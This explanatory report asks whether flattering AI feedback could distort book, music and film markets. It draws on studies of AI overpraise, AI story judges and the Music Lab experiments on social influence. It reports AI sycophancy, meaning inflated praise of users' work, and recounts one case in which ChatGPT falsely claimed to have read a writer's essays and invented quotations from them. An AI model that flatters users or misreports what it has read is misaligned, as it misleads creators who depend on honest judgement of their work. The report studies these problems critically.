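# Could uniformly flattering AI feedback distort cultural markets and creative careers?

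## What is flattering AI feedback, and where does it enter a cultural market?

Flattering AI feedback is more praise from an AI system than a piece of work deserves. Writers, musicians and screenwriters now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude for opinions on their drafts, and often get this kind of praise. Researchers treat it as a form of sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to please users even when that makes their answers less accurate. They have mostly studied sycophancy as agreement, such as when a model drops a correct answer after the user objects, and have studied praise less.

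One reason to worry about flattery in cultural markets in particular (the trade in books, music, films and similar works) is that a song can't be tested the way a spreadsheet formula can. Someone who gets flattering feedback on a faulty formula will soon find out, because it won't work.

### Why cultural markets are unusual

People can inspect a chair before they buy it, but they learn whether a novel is any good only by reading it, after they have spent the money and time. Economists call goods like novels experience goods. Their buyers rely on substitutes for their own judgement, such as reviews, star ratings, familiar names and friends' tips.

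They need those substitutes all the more because creators make far more work than anyone could sample. MIT IDE, a digital economy research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, followed self-published genre books from January 2023 to March 2026. The total catalogue grew 38-fold while quarterly sales grew 7-fold. The comparison is a little unfair because the catalogue is a running total, which can only rise, while sales are counted per quarter. But revenue per book also fell across most genres, which suggests that the number of books did grow faster than sales.

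Sales are also very unequal, with a few works taking most of the money and most selling hardly at all. A misjudgement about a possible hit therefore costs much more than one about a book that would have sold two hundred copies either way. The median British author earned only £7,000 in 2022, according to a figure cited in the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*.

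Gatekeepers such as literary agents, editors, record labels, festivals and prize juries choose much of what reaches an audience. Their mistakes are hard to spot because the public never sees the manuscripts that agents turn down. Authors can bypass agents by self-publishing, but they must then find readers in a crowded catalogue on their own.

### What counts as flattery

*Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful definition. It defines excessive praise as praise beyond what the situation warrants, which depends on both how good the contribution is and how good it would be expected to be from that person. For example, a five-year-old who gets a simple sum right has earned a cheer, but an engineer who does the same has not.

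Formally, they score the quality of the contribution (V) and the person's expected ability (E) from 0 to 1, and set the warranted praise W at

W = α · σ(β₀ + β₁(V − E))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve, and α, β₀ and β₁ are constants that the researchers fitted to human judgements. Beating expectations raises the warranted praise, W, but never above α. They add up the strength of the praise in the reply to get P, and the excess is P − W, or zero if the reply gave less praise than was warranted. They calculate this separately for praise of the person, the effort and the result, and combine the three excesses with weights.

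Praise in this sense does not include comfort such as "I understand why you feel that way", which soothes the user without judging the work. The line between fair and excessive praise is blurry, as people can roughly recognise flattery but disagree about middling cases. When two veteran schoolteachers labelled replies independently, their agreement was 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and their agreement with the researchers averaged 0.45.

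This definition suits a classroom better than a market. Under it, a beginner whose first story is surprisingly competent has earned warm praise, but may still have written something nobody would pay for, because book buyers make no allowance for inexperience. Fair encouragement can therefore mislead an author who takes it as a forecast of sales.

### Five stories and their scores

Overgenerous judging can distort scores in several ways, each causing different damage. Suppose a careful reader scores each of five short stories out of ten, and three faulty judges then score the same stories.

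| Story | Careful reader | Inflation | Compression | Shared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 10 | 9.0 | 5 |
| B | 7 | 9 | 8.8 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 8.4 | 8 |
| D | 4 | 6 | 8.2 | 4 |
| E | 2 | 4 | 7.8 | 2 |

Inflation is a general rise in scores. If every story gains two points, the ranking stays the same, so a magazine editor with room for two stories still prints A and B.

Compression narrows the gap between the praise for strong work and the praise for weak work. Six points used to separate the best story from the worst, and now 1.2 points do. The stories are still in the same order, but that order is easily lost. Rounding the scores to whole numbers leaves A and B tied on 9, and C, D and E tied on 8. If the judge's scores also vary by half a point between readings, the editor will often pick the wrong stories.

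Enough inflation also causes compression, because scales have a maximum. If each of the careful reader's scores rose by five points, capped at ten, A, B and C would all get full marks.

Shared error is a misjudgement that many evaluators make together. In the last column, every judge marks A down for its odd structure and marks C up for its polish. C now comes first, but the error doesn't show in the totals because the average score and the spread are exactly the same as the careful reader's. Adding judges doesn't remove shared error. Each score can be treated as the true value, plus an error common to all judges, plus an error private to each. If private errors are typically two points, averaging a hundred judges reduces that part to about 0.2 points but leaves the common part unchanged. The average score from a hundred people who consult the same AI model may therefore be little more accurate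 than one person's score.

### Three routes into the market

The most familiar route is private feedback. A songwriter plays a demo to a chatbot and receives praise that nobody else hears about. In a 2025 survey by BookBub, a book-promotion company, 74% of authors who use generative AI said they do not even disclose that use to readers. Private praise affects a market only if it changes what creators do. They might publish a draft that they would otherwise have revised, send it to forty agents, write two more like it, or give up a day job.

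Creators' behavior can change a good deal, though. iAfrica reports, from the Cambridge research, that the novelist Lizbeth Crawford uses AI to spot plot holes and streamline editing, and has gone from one novel a year to three, with a target of five. The case shows one way private feedback can affect the books that reach the market, but nothing in it suggests the feedback was flattering.

Inflated scores are harmless to the magazine editor but do damage on this route, because the author of story D sees only one score, a 6, and has no others to compare it with.

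Flattering feedback can also enter through gatekeepers, such as agents or festivals that use AI to sort submissions. Gatekeepers compare works, so a general rise in scores need not affect their choices. Compression is a problem because bunched scores make works harder to tell apart. Errors shared between gatekeepers are worse, because a writer rejected by one agent can normally try another, but this helps much less if both agents rely on the same model.

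There is little evidence that cultural gatekeepers already use AI to choose work. Bernoff's *A.I. and the Writing Profession* (2025) found that 61% of content editors and 33% of copy editors use AI at least sometimes, but the question covered writing, editing and research and did not single out choosing manuscripts. A closer case comes from film, where studios have long paid readers for "coverage", a short report on whether a script is worth pursuing. The Australian Writers' Guild's *AI Script Coverage Services* (2026) warns writers about companies that sell AI-generated coverage and employ no script assessors. In this case, writers receive the gatekeeper's type of report as private feedback.

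The last route is the public signal, meaning the ratings, reviews, charts and prizes that audiences see before they choose. The Music Lab experiments with artificial song markets showed that such signals can change which works succeed. AI enters when somebody posts AI-written reviews or a shop displays an AI-generated assessment beside the product. This feedback may also be negative. Some of the British novelists in the Cambridge study described bad online reviews of their books that showed signs of AI authorship, such as jumbled character names, though this does not prove that AI wrote them.

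### How many creators ask AI for feedback?

Surveys usually measure AI use in general, much of which is research, clean-up or marketing. Fewer creators want AI to judge their own work, and figures for that share are harder to find.

The best numbers come from Bernoff's survey of 1,190 writing professionals, 61% of whom use AI at least sometimes. Of those users, 51% have it look for flaws and inconsistencies in their writing, and 46% use it as a "devil's advocate" to find weaknesses. About three in ten of all the professionals surveyed therefore use AI for each task. More users (63%) have AI generate text that they then edit, though only 7% publish such text without significant editing. Among the heaviest users, 85% ask AI to look for flaws, compared with 28% of dabblers.

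The survey drew its sample from the networks of sponsoring organisations, so the sample may not represent the profession. Gotham Ghostwriters, the agency behind the survey, has begun a second edition to measure how use and attitudes have changed since the first.

Both of these tasks are requests for criticism. A writer who asks for a devil's advocate is trying to avoid flattery, but the survey doesn't measure how often this works. Others want support rather than criticism. One respondent described AI as an "emotional support robot" that encourages them to keep going.

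Novelists are more divided. Bernoff found that 42% of 291 fiction authors use AI at least sometimes. Among BookBub's 1,229 respondents, nearly all of whom have self-published, about 45% use it. According to Authors A.I.'s *How authors are (really) using AI*, BookBub found that 70% of those users edit with AI, which is nearly a third of the whole sample. In the Cambridge survey of 258 published British novelists, nine in ten of whom have traditional publishers, a third use AI for something, but only about 8% use it to edit text they wrote without it.

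The gap is only suggestive, because editing is broader than feedback and the surveys used different recruitment methods and questions. If the gap is real, AI's opinion has the most influence among authors who may have no publisher's editor to contradict it.

The data for music are weaker. Muse Group's *Real musicians on AI in music* (2026) surveyed 1,200 users of the company's own products, such as the notation program MuseScore, and found that 69.7% had used an AI feature in the previous three months. The figure was 31.8% for practice help, which includes feedback on mistakes and tempo, and 46.2% for generating ideas. Such feedback is about how someone plays, such as whether a guitarist came in late, rather than whether the song is worth releasing.

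LANDR's *How Musicians Really Use AI* (2025) reports that 87% of 1,241 music makers use AI somewhere in their work. LANDR sells AI mastering and drew the sample from its own community. *AI & Music Tech In 2026* (Inglis, 2026) describes a survey of almost 1,200 creators, mostly experienced professionals, in which only one in five uses AI regularly and about half use it occasionally or as an experiment. Neither source gives a figure for feedback, so the number of songwriters who ask a chatbot whether a song is good remains unknown.

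*Understanding Screenwriters’ Practices, Attitudes, and Future Expectations in Human-AI Co-Creation* (2025) identified four roles that the screenwriters in its study would like AI to play, including an "audience" that gives feedback.

Editors say they already see the flattery in their work. Bernoff (2026), in *10 painful truths about your AI-assisted book manuscript*, warns that AI will probably lull authors into complacency unless they firmly and repeatedly tell it to be critical. Bransford (2026), in *Why AI Can Never Replace a Human Editor*, makes a similar complaint and adds that AI nudges writers towards convention. Bransford also describes chatbots that readily agreed that the chef Anthony Bourdain sounded like the cartoon rooster Foghorn Leghorn. These are anecdotes from people who sell human editing. The editors may well be right, but they see only the manuscripts that come to them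 and cannot compare these with what the same authors would have written without AI.

### Why "uniform" flattery is a limiting case

No current AI system praises everything equally. Vennemeyer and colleagues found excessive praise in 12% to 32% of replies, depending on the model, and far more of it on moral questions than on chemistry. Users also vary in whether they ask for encouragement or harsh criticism. Uniform flattery is an extreme case that is useful for reasoning, like a market with no transaction costs.

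If an AI gives every story a 9 and everybody knows it, the score carries no information and sensible people ignore it. They lose a judgement that might have been useful, but they aren't pushed towards the wrong story. Flattery does more harm than that only if people take the 9 at face value, or if the praise is slightly uneven, so that a 9.1 beats a 9.0 and people mistake a meaningless difference for merit.

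## How much do AI systems overpraise creative work?

The most careful measurements of AI flattery used moral arguments and nonsense aphorisms rather than songs or novels. Other researchers have compared AI and human scores for stories and poems, but the AI wasn't talking to the writer. Any estimate for creative feedback has to draw on both kinds of study, so it is rough.

### Measuring excess praise

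Vennemeyer and colleagues, as described earlier, count the excess as the praise given, P, minus the praise warranted, W, and never less than zero. To get P, they have an AI model go through the reply sentence by sentence and rate the strength of any praise from 0 to 1. "That's correct" rates near the bottom and "an exceptionally insightful observation" near the top. With the constants they fitted, the formula for W from quality, V, and expected ability, E, is

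W = 3.22 · σ(−1.34 + 4.23(V − E))

One of the invented users is a therapist who offers a thin moral argument, that "being there seems better than walking away". Claude Sonnet 4.6 called it "a strong, nuanced answer that most people would not arrive at naturally". Suppose the argument is worth 0.3, the therapist's expected ability is 0.7, and the reply contains two sentences of praise rated 0.5 and 0.7, so P is 1.2. The first row of the table shows the result for these made-up numbers, and the other rows show the results when better arguments receive the same praise.

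| Argument | V | E | W | P | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse than expected | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.15 | 1.2 | 1.05 |
| As good as expected | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.67 | 1.2 | 0.53 |
| Much better than expected | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.47 | 1.2 | 0 |

Two of the researchers read 1,000 replies and marked the praise as fair or excessive, and the team used part of that set to fit the constants. W therefore models two people's judgment of when praise is excessive, not an independent standard of merit.

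The measure matches human judgments fairly well. Given one reply that the researchers had called excessive and one they had called fair, it scores the excessive one higher about 92% of the time, compared with 70% for GPT-5.4 judging the same replies directly. On the two schoolteachers' labels, the figures are 84% and 70%. Asking a second chatbot whether the first one was flattering is therefore a weak safeguard.

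### How often four models overpraised

The team gave each of four models 13,200 prompts. The prompts varied the user, the subject and the quality of the contribution, and half of them ended with the question "What do you think?"

| Model | Any praise | Excessive praise | Excessive, no question | Excessive, with question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.1% | 12.0% | 10.0% | 13.9% |
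| Qwen3 30B | 81.8% | 29.0% | 20.4% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.2% | 32.3% | 29.1% | 35.6% |

Most replies that contained praise were not excessive by this measure. But all four models overpraised more when the user asked for an opinion, which is what a writer seeking feedback does. (The size of GPT-5.4's rise is doubtful. Its last two figures should average out near its overall rate of 15.1%, and they average 11%.)

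The subject affected overpraise far more than the question did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised in 0.3% of replies about chemistry, 1.3% about economics and 41.9% about moral arguments, where GPT-5.4 reached 53.9% and DeepSeek 67.7%. The pattern is less clear in the researchers' own hand labels. By those labels, Claude's rate was 17% on school mathematics, so overpraise can be common even in a subject with right answers.

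The closest thing to creative work in the test was a set of computer-generated sentences that sound deep but mean very little. The user presented each as their own and said they thought it was profound. Given "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance", Claude found "a poetic, contemplative quality". Based on hand labels, GPT-5.4 and Claude each overpraised these sentences about a quarter of the time. That rate is high for sentences with so little meaning, but about three quarters of replies avoided overpraise despite the user's fairly strong hint.

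AI systems probably overpraise stories and songs at rates closer to those for moral arguments than to those for chemistry, because stories and songs, like moral arguments, can't be checked against a correct answer. This is a guess, since Vennemeyer and colleagues tested no stories, and a story is much longer than an aphorism and gives a critic more to assess.

### Good and bad work get similar praise

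How often a model overpraises matters less to an author than whether its praise increases when the work gets better. Better work does get more praise on average, but the difference is small. The researchers sorted the exchanges into ten groups by how much praise they warranted. For GPT-5.4, average warranted praise rose about 200-fold, from 0.04 in the lowest group to 8.12 in the highest, while the praise it gave rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. Claude's praise ranged from 0.51 to 2.06, Qwen's from 0.81 to 2.28 and DeepSeek's from 1.29 to 3.06.

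The 200-fold figure overstates the problem. Praise for the person, the effort and the result each have the same fitted curve, which can't go above 3.22, so the 8.12 appears to be the sum of all three. The labels also recorded only whether praise was excessive. Where it wasn't, the excess would be zero whether W, the praise deserved, was 3 or 8, so nobody judged that the best contributions deserved 8 units. The figures for the praise given don't depend on the height of that curve, though, and a fourfold range is still narrow when the contributions run from far below expectations to far above them.

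Telling the model who you are doesn't help much either. Praise for moral arguments and profound-sounding sentences stayed common regardless of the user's expected ability. A professional novelist who states her credentials, hoping to be judged by professional standards, may be treated like a beginner.

The models also tended to overpraise ordinary contributions by calling them insightful, nuanced or sophisticated. Their congratulations on completing a task were much less likely to be excessive. Insight and nuance are a large part of what authors want feedback on, and the models' praise is least reliable for these qualities.

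### AI scores for stories and poems

Researchers have studied chatbots' flattery of creative writing since at least 2023, when Sharma and colleagues tested chatbots' feedback on texts that included poems and arguments. As *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) describes, the chatbot evaluated the same work while the user claimed to like it, dislike it, have written it or not have written it. Many chatbots reliably gave more positive feedback on work the user was invested in, according to *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026).

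The design is clever because nobody has to decide how good the poem is. The text stays the same, so any change in the verdict must come from what the user said. But the design can't establish which verdict was right, and the chatbots of 2023 are long out of date.

Researchers test whether AI verdicts are right by comparing them with human ones. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, 2026) asked people and an AI judge to rate 200 short stories on a five-point scale. Half came from a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to prompts, and five AI models wrote the rest. Neither the people nor the AI judge was told which stories were human-written.

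| Average creativity score | People | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Stories by humans | 3.16 | 4.90 |
| Stories by AI | 3.27 | 5.00 |

The inflation is more than 1.7 points. All 100 AI-written stories got full marks for creativity. The human-written stories got different scores, but the judge's ranking of them had little to do with the readers' ranking. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order, the correlation was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. It was highest, at 0.31, for elaboration, which is roughly how detailed a story is. The judge's creativity scores also followed elaboration more closely than any other quality, so an author who revised to please this judge would probably add description.

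The judge had no author to please, so its generous scores weren't flattery in the ordinary sense, and politeness to users can't fully explain why AI scores run high. The study used a single open-source judge, and other models may behave differently. The gap in averages might also matter less than it looks, because people and machines can use a five-point scale differently, though this doesn't explain the weak correlations as easily.

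In *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry* (2025), two professional scholars scored 150 poems that three AI models had written in the style of the Tang dynasty. One model, Gemma, often broke the rules of the verse form and occasionally dropped English words into the Chinese. The scholars gave its poems an average of 1.72 for prosody and 4.56 for keeping to the theme. The AI judges missed the faults and scored Gemma almost level with Qwen, whose poems the scholars rated far higher. It is surprising that the AI judges shared this error, since metre is one of the few parts of a poem that a judge can check against rules.

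*Poller* (2026) describes a similar ceiling with GPT-4, a much older model, which often gave poetry translations full marks or close to it.

AI judges can also be too harsh. Those in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) tended to rate story plots as unoriginal. Only three of 300 plots scored at least four for both logic and originality, and the judges rejected 147 of the 150 that the researchers counted as creative. Their harshness did not make them better at telling creative plots from uncreative ones. The wording of the scale may explain part of the harshness, since a four for originality required a plot to be "refreshingly different".

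More specialised systems seem to do better. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a small model that Yang and Jin trained on reader reviews in 2025. It matched human ratings of book-length stories more closely than GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, did. Another team had a model map the causal links between a story's events before scoring it, which improved its correlation with human ratings by 3.6% to 16.6%. These gains are modest, and readers disagree so much about fiction that no judge could match all of them.

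All of these comparisons concern text, and they leave open how an AI would score a song.

### Praise for essays that ChatGPT had not read

In June 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published screenshots of a conversation with ChatGPT that Stone and Stojnić discuss in detail. Guinzburg wanted help choosing which of her essays to mention in a letter to a literary agent. ChatGPT promised to read them "the same way an editor or agent would". When she sent a link to the first, it called the essay "a stunning piece" and praised her "unflinching emotional clarity".

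ChatGPT had not retrieved the essay. Guinzburg became suspicious only later, when its comments on another piece left out Madonna and Instagram. She asked whether it was really reading them. It replied that it had read "every word" and quoted lines she had never written. When she pointed this out, it apologised and said it could usually read pieces on Medium, which hosted the first essay, though it hadn't read those either.

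Praise for an unread essay can't depend on how good the essay is. Her worst piece would have received equally warm praise, so the praise couldn't help her make her choice. The problem was hard to notice because the compliments were vague enough to fit almost any personal essay.

This is one conversation, and Stone and Stojnić chose it because it went so badly wrong. It also mixes two faults, flattery and the failure to admit that the chatbot couldn't open the link. A chatbot that admitted this would have avoided the problem, however much it flattered people whose work it could read.

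### Why training rewards praise

A language model first learns to imitate internet text, and developers then usually train it on human preferences. Raters compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which reply they will choose, and developers adjust the chatbot until its replies score well with the second model. Stone and Stojnić call sycophancy a natural side effect of this training, since raters often prefer a reply that agrees with a mistaken user to one that disappoints the user.

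Training a chatbot on raters' choices can turn their slight preference for warmth into a strong tendency in its replies. Suppose raters pick the warmer of two otherwise equal replies 55% of the time. The standard formula for turning choices into rewards gives the warm reply an advantage of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Developers normally also penalise the chatbot for drifting from its earlier behaviour. If that penalty has a weight of 0.1, and the chatbot used to give the two replies equally often, the highest-scoring mix favours the warm one by e^(0.2/0.1), or about 7 to 1, which means the chatbot would give the warm reply about 88% of the time.

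Little counters this pressure when the work is creative. A rater can look up a chemistry answer and mark down a reply that is kind but wrong, but has no such way to check whether a poem is good, so kindness counts for more. This explanation would fit the gap between chemistry and moral arguments, though Vennemeyer and colleagues didn't test it.

Users still rate candid models lower. Naveed and Fain had about 400 people either discuss policy questions with GPT-5.4-mini or get its feedback on emails they had drafted. One version of the model had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, two had instructions to flatter (gently or heavily), and one had no special instructions. People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. The finished emails were about equally good whichever version people used, so worse help doesn't seem to explain the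 lower ratings. A developer who trained a model on those ratings would be training it to be less candid.

However, the two flattering versions scored no higher than the default. Extra flattery apparently doesn't benefit a developer, and it can backfire, as OpenAI had already found. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users complained about how much it fawned on them. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had become "overly flattering or agreeable", according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless* (2026). Roth reports in *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update* that the company released the update even though some expert testers thought the model seemed "slightly off".

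OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. According to an unofficial account, *OpenAI's Latest Tech Report*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with the model develop over time. Short-term feedback favors flattery because a compliment feels good at once, while an author may need months of rejections to discover that it was undeserved. Complaints led OpenAI to correct the most blatant flattery within days, but they would do much less about a chatbot that is only slightly too kind, because its users may never notice.

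### Newer models and blunter prompts

Developers report progress since then. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, describes about 4,100 test sessions in which one AI model probed the new one and another scored its behavior. In these tests, Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic overall than earlier Claude models, but it did worse than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on what Anthropic calls "wet blanket" replies, meaning excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing ones. Anthropic reports the same pattern for Claude Sonnet 5, with sycophancy "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6 and a slight increase in wet-blanket replies. Sonnet 4.6 overpraised in 12.0% of Vennemeyer and colleagues' tests, so Sonnet 5 would presumably do better on them.

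It is hard to say how much better AI systems have become. Anthropic's sycophancy score combines excessive praise with excessive agreement and apology, and Anthropic treats such scores as useful mainly for comparing models. The test scenarios cover topics from weapons to personal finance, so a model's average score could improve even if it still overpraised short stories. TechRadar found that people think recent versions of ChatGPT are less relentlessly agreeable than GPT-4o, but that Reddit users are split on whether the problem has gone away.

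Instructions make a large difference, so authors don't have to wait for better models. When Naveed and Fain's simulated users kept pressing GPT-5.4-mini to accept a wrong answer, its accuracy was 59.6% by default, 81.9% with instructions to put accuracy first, and 8.7% with instructions to flatter heavily. A novelist can ask a chatbot to put accuracy first, or say that the manuscript is somebody else's, which removes the personal stake that swayed chatbots in 2023.

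Neither method is sure to improve a chatbot's literary judgement. The accuracy figures come from questions with known answers, and sticking to a fact is a different skill from noticing that a second act drags. A chatbot told to be brutal may just take two points off every story, which would make its feedback sound much more honest without helping the author decide which story to send out.

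## How do signals from other people decide what becomes a hit?

Inflated praise can mislead an audience only if people let other people's opinions guide them. They often do, but it is hard to tell how much this mattered for any particular hit, because nobody can rerun history to see how often it would succeed. Eight publishers turned down the first Harry Potter book, for example, but a fan can still argue that readers were always going to love it. Salganik and Watts (2009) use this example in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* to explain why they studied an artificial market, which they could run many times.

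### Eight copies of one music market

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a music market set up on a website called Music Lab. Between October 2004 and March 2005, 14,341 visitors, mostly young Americans, saw a menu of 48 songs by unknown bands. They clicked on a song, gave it one to five stars while it played, and could then download it for free.

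The researchers wanted obscure bands so that visitors would not already have opinions about them. They dropped any band that had played in more than ten states or given more than 15 concerts in the past month. A student radio DJ and a music editor recognised none of the remaining bands. Visitors' own reports of which bands they knew were less reliable, as about 14% said they had heard of Peter on Fire, a band the researchers had made up.

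The site sent a fifth of the visitors to an independent world, where they saw only the names of the songs and bands. It sent the others at random to eight influence worlds, where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. The influence worlds had the same songs and all the counts started at zero, so a large gap between a song's results in two of them couldn't come from the song itself.

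The team ran this design twice, with about 7,000 people each time. In experiment 1, the songs appeared in a three-column grid, in a random order for each visitor. In experiment 2, the influence worlds showed them in a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, which made popularity much more noticeable. According to Salganik and Watts, a visitor who saw the grid had about a 20% chance of playing the most popular song and a 7% chance of playing an average one. In the ranked list, the chances were almost 50% and about 5%.

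### How to measure inequality and luck

Both of the researchers' measures start from a song's market share, mᵢ, which is its downloads divided by all the downloads in that world. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists also use for incomes. With S songs it is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |mᵢ − mⱼ| / 2S

The sum runs over every ordered pair of songs, so each pair counts twice. G is 0 if all songs have equal shares and close to 1 if one song out of many takes everything.

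Unpredictability compares worlds instead of songs. For song i, it is the average gap between the song's shares in two worlds, j and k, over all pairs of worlds:

uᵢ = average of |mᵢⱼ − mᵢₖ|

The market's unpredictability, U, is the average of uᵢ over all the songs. Here is a toy market with three songs, two worlds and 100 downloads in each.

| Song | Share in world 1 | Share in world 2 | Gap between worlds |
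|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

In world 1, the songs' shares differ by 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, which add up to 1.0. Counting each pair twice gives 2.0, and dividing by 2S = 6 gives G = 0.33. In world 2, the differences are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.6, so G = 2.4/6 = 0.40. Unpredictability is (0.4 + 0.4 + 0)/3 = 0.27.

A market can be both unequal and predictable. If world 2 had been an exact copy of world 1, inequality (G) would be 0.33 in both, but unpredictability (U) would be zero, and anyone who knew the results in one world could predict the results in the other.

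### What visible download counts did

The next table gives the results for the real songs. The Gini figures come from Salganik and Watts, and the unpredictability figures from *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012), a reanalysis of the same data.

| | Experiment 1 (random grid) | Experiment 2 (ranked list) |
|---|---|---|
| Gini, independent world | 0.24 | 0.19 |
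| Gini, influence worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Unpredictability, independent world | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Unpredictability, influence worlds | 0.008 | 0.013 |

The unpredictability figures look small because 48 songs share the market, so the average song gets only 0.021 of it. In the ranked list, a song's share typically differed between two worlds by about 60% of that average. For the independent world, the researchers split the visitors into two random groups, and a song's share typically differed between the groups by about 20% of the average, which reflects chance differences in who visited.

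Visible counts therefore made success both more unequal and less predictable. A stronger signal clearly increased inequality, since every world in experiment 2 was more unequal than any in experiment 1. The evidence that a stronger signal makes success less predictable is weaker. Unpredictability rose by about half between the experiments, but Salganik and Watts note that this rise falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The participants also differed, with women making up 36% of the first experiment and 74% of the second.

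Salganik and colleagues measured a song's appeal by its market share in the independent world. They found that in the influence worlds, the best songs rarely did poorly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The best songs had the most unpredictable market shares, and the middling ones had the most unpredictable ranks.

Salganik and Watts also calculated how much perfect market research would help a record executive. An executive who knew every song's exact share in the independent world of experiment 2, and used it to forecast an influence world, would have only 16% less error than one who assumed that all 48 songs would do equally well. Likewise, even a completely candid AI that knew how much people would like a song without seeing other people's choices could not predict with much confidence whether it would be a hit, so a flop is poor evidence that earlier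 praise was flattery.

### A different crowd

Young Americans may be unusually keen to follow each other, so Salganik and Watts repeated experiment 2 with a different group. They emailed 13,546 participants from an unrelated study. The emails and the web posts that followed brought in 2,930 visitors, whom the site divided among two influence worlds and one independent world. They were older, more often male and more international than the earlier participants. They also played about twice as many songs and liked them less, with an average rating of 2.6 stars instead of 3.3.

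Visible counts again increased inequality and unpredictability, but different songs won. "Life's Mystery", by the singer Dante, had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight earlier influence worlds. This time it came fifth in one world and sixth in the other. Using results from one crowd's influence worlds to forecast the other's would have been about as accurate as guessing.

Unpredictability seemed to be lower than in experiment 2. Salganik and Watts suspect that this is because people played more songs, so appealing ones were less likely to go unnoticed. The result is tentative because there were only two influence worlds, and so only one pair to compare. If it holds, false signals should do the most damage in markets where people sample little before they buy, such as the market for novels.

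### Do the counts change what people like?

A download takes two decisions, because a visitor first chooses a song to play and then decides whether to keep it. Krumme and colleagues argue that the counts affected only the first. In their model, the chance that a visitor plays song i next is

P(i) = Vᵢ(αAᵢ + Dᵢ) / Σⱼ Vⱼ(αAⱼ + Dⱼ)

V is how noticeable the song's position on the screen is, A is how attractive its title is, and D is its download count so far. The visitor then downloads the song with a fixed probability that doesn't depend on the count. The constant α sets how many downloads it takes for popularity to matter as much as titles. The best-fitting α was 900 for the grid and 200 for the ranked list. Since each world ended with about 1,000 downloads, popularity began to matter more than titles early on in the ranked-list worlds, but only near the end in the grid worlds.

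This simple model fits well. For experiment 2, it gives a Gini of 0.52, compared with an average of 0.51 in the real worlds, and an unpredictability of 0.012, compared with 0.013. In the model, the counts don't change people's opinion of a song they have heard, so the results can be explained without that effect.

Krumme and colleagues point out that songs with attractive titles were no more likely than others to be downloaded once played. But this finding comes from the independent world, where nobody saw download counts, so it doesn't rule out an effect of counts on whether people download a song after playing it. In the 2009 replication, visitors who could see counts downloaded 19% of the songs they played, while the others downloaded 14%. The counts may have made the songs sound better, or they may have just steered people to better songs.

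After 100,000 simulated plays, compared with about 2,500 in each world of the real experiment, the model's unpredictability almost vanished when the counts were hidden. When they were visible, it fell only to 0.008, and inequality rose further. A bigger audience therefore removes the randomness that comes from who happens to take part, but much less of the randomness that comes from people following each other.

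### One vote on a news site

Comments on a news site are a better test of whether signals change opinions, because readers can see the comment and its score together. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) ran a five-month experiment on a site similar to Reddit, where users vote comments up or down. They randomly gave new comments an up-vote, a down-vote or neither. The experiment covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News.

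The next person to see a comment with a false up-vote was 32% more likely to up-vote it than an untouched one. The effect accumulated, and these comments ended up with ratings 25% higher on average. False down-votes had no lasting effect. They attracted some further down-votes, but also corrective up-votes from other readers, and the two roughly cancelled out.

If book readers and music listeners behave the same way, false praise will do more lasting harm than false criticism. People who think a novel has been unfairly panned may well write to defend it, but fewer would bother to mark down an overpraised novel that they think is merely decent.

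False votes changed some people's opinions and also led more people to vote, since a comment with a vote on it attracts attention. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, says the team found little sign that false votes drew in a different type of voter, such as habitual enthusiasts, and that changes of opinion are at least one significant part of the explanation.

It is unclear how far this extends beyond the site. Comments on politics, business, and culture and society showed herding, while those on economics, IT, general news and "fun" did not. Duncan Watts, one of the Music Lab researchers, asked in the MIT News report whether the bias towards positive votes was peculiar to this site. People may also think harder before buying a book than before voting on a comment, which takes a second and costs nothing.

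### The first push matters most

In 2014, the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt and colleagues tested whether more fake praise brings proportionally more success. If it does, whoever buys the most would win. They ran field experiments on the crowdfunding platform Kickstarter, the review site Epinions, Wikipedia and the petition site Change.org (Healy, 2014, *Success Breeds Success up to a Point*). The researchers picked recipients at random, gave them an early success such as a donation, and compared them with others who got nothing.

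Recipients later did significantly better, but larger gifts added little. On Kickstarter, projects given four initial donations did far better than those given none, but only slightly better than those given one. Soong Moon Kang, one of the researchers, says in *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014) that "it's the initial boost that matters" and that help has much more effect on people who start with very little.

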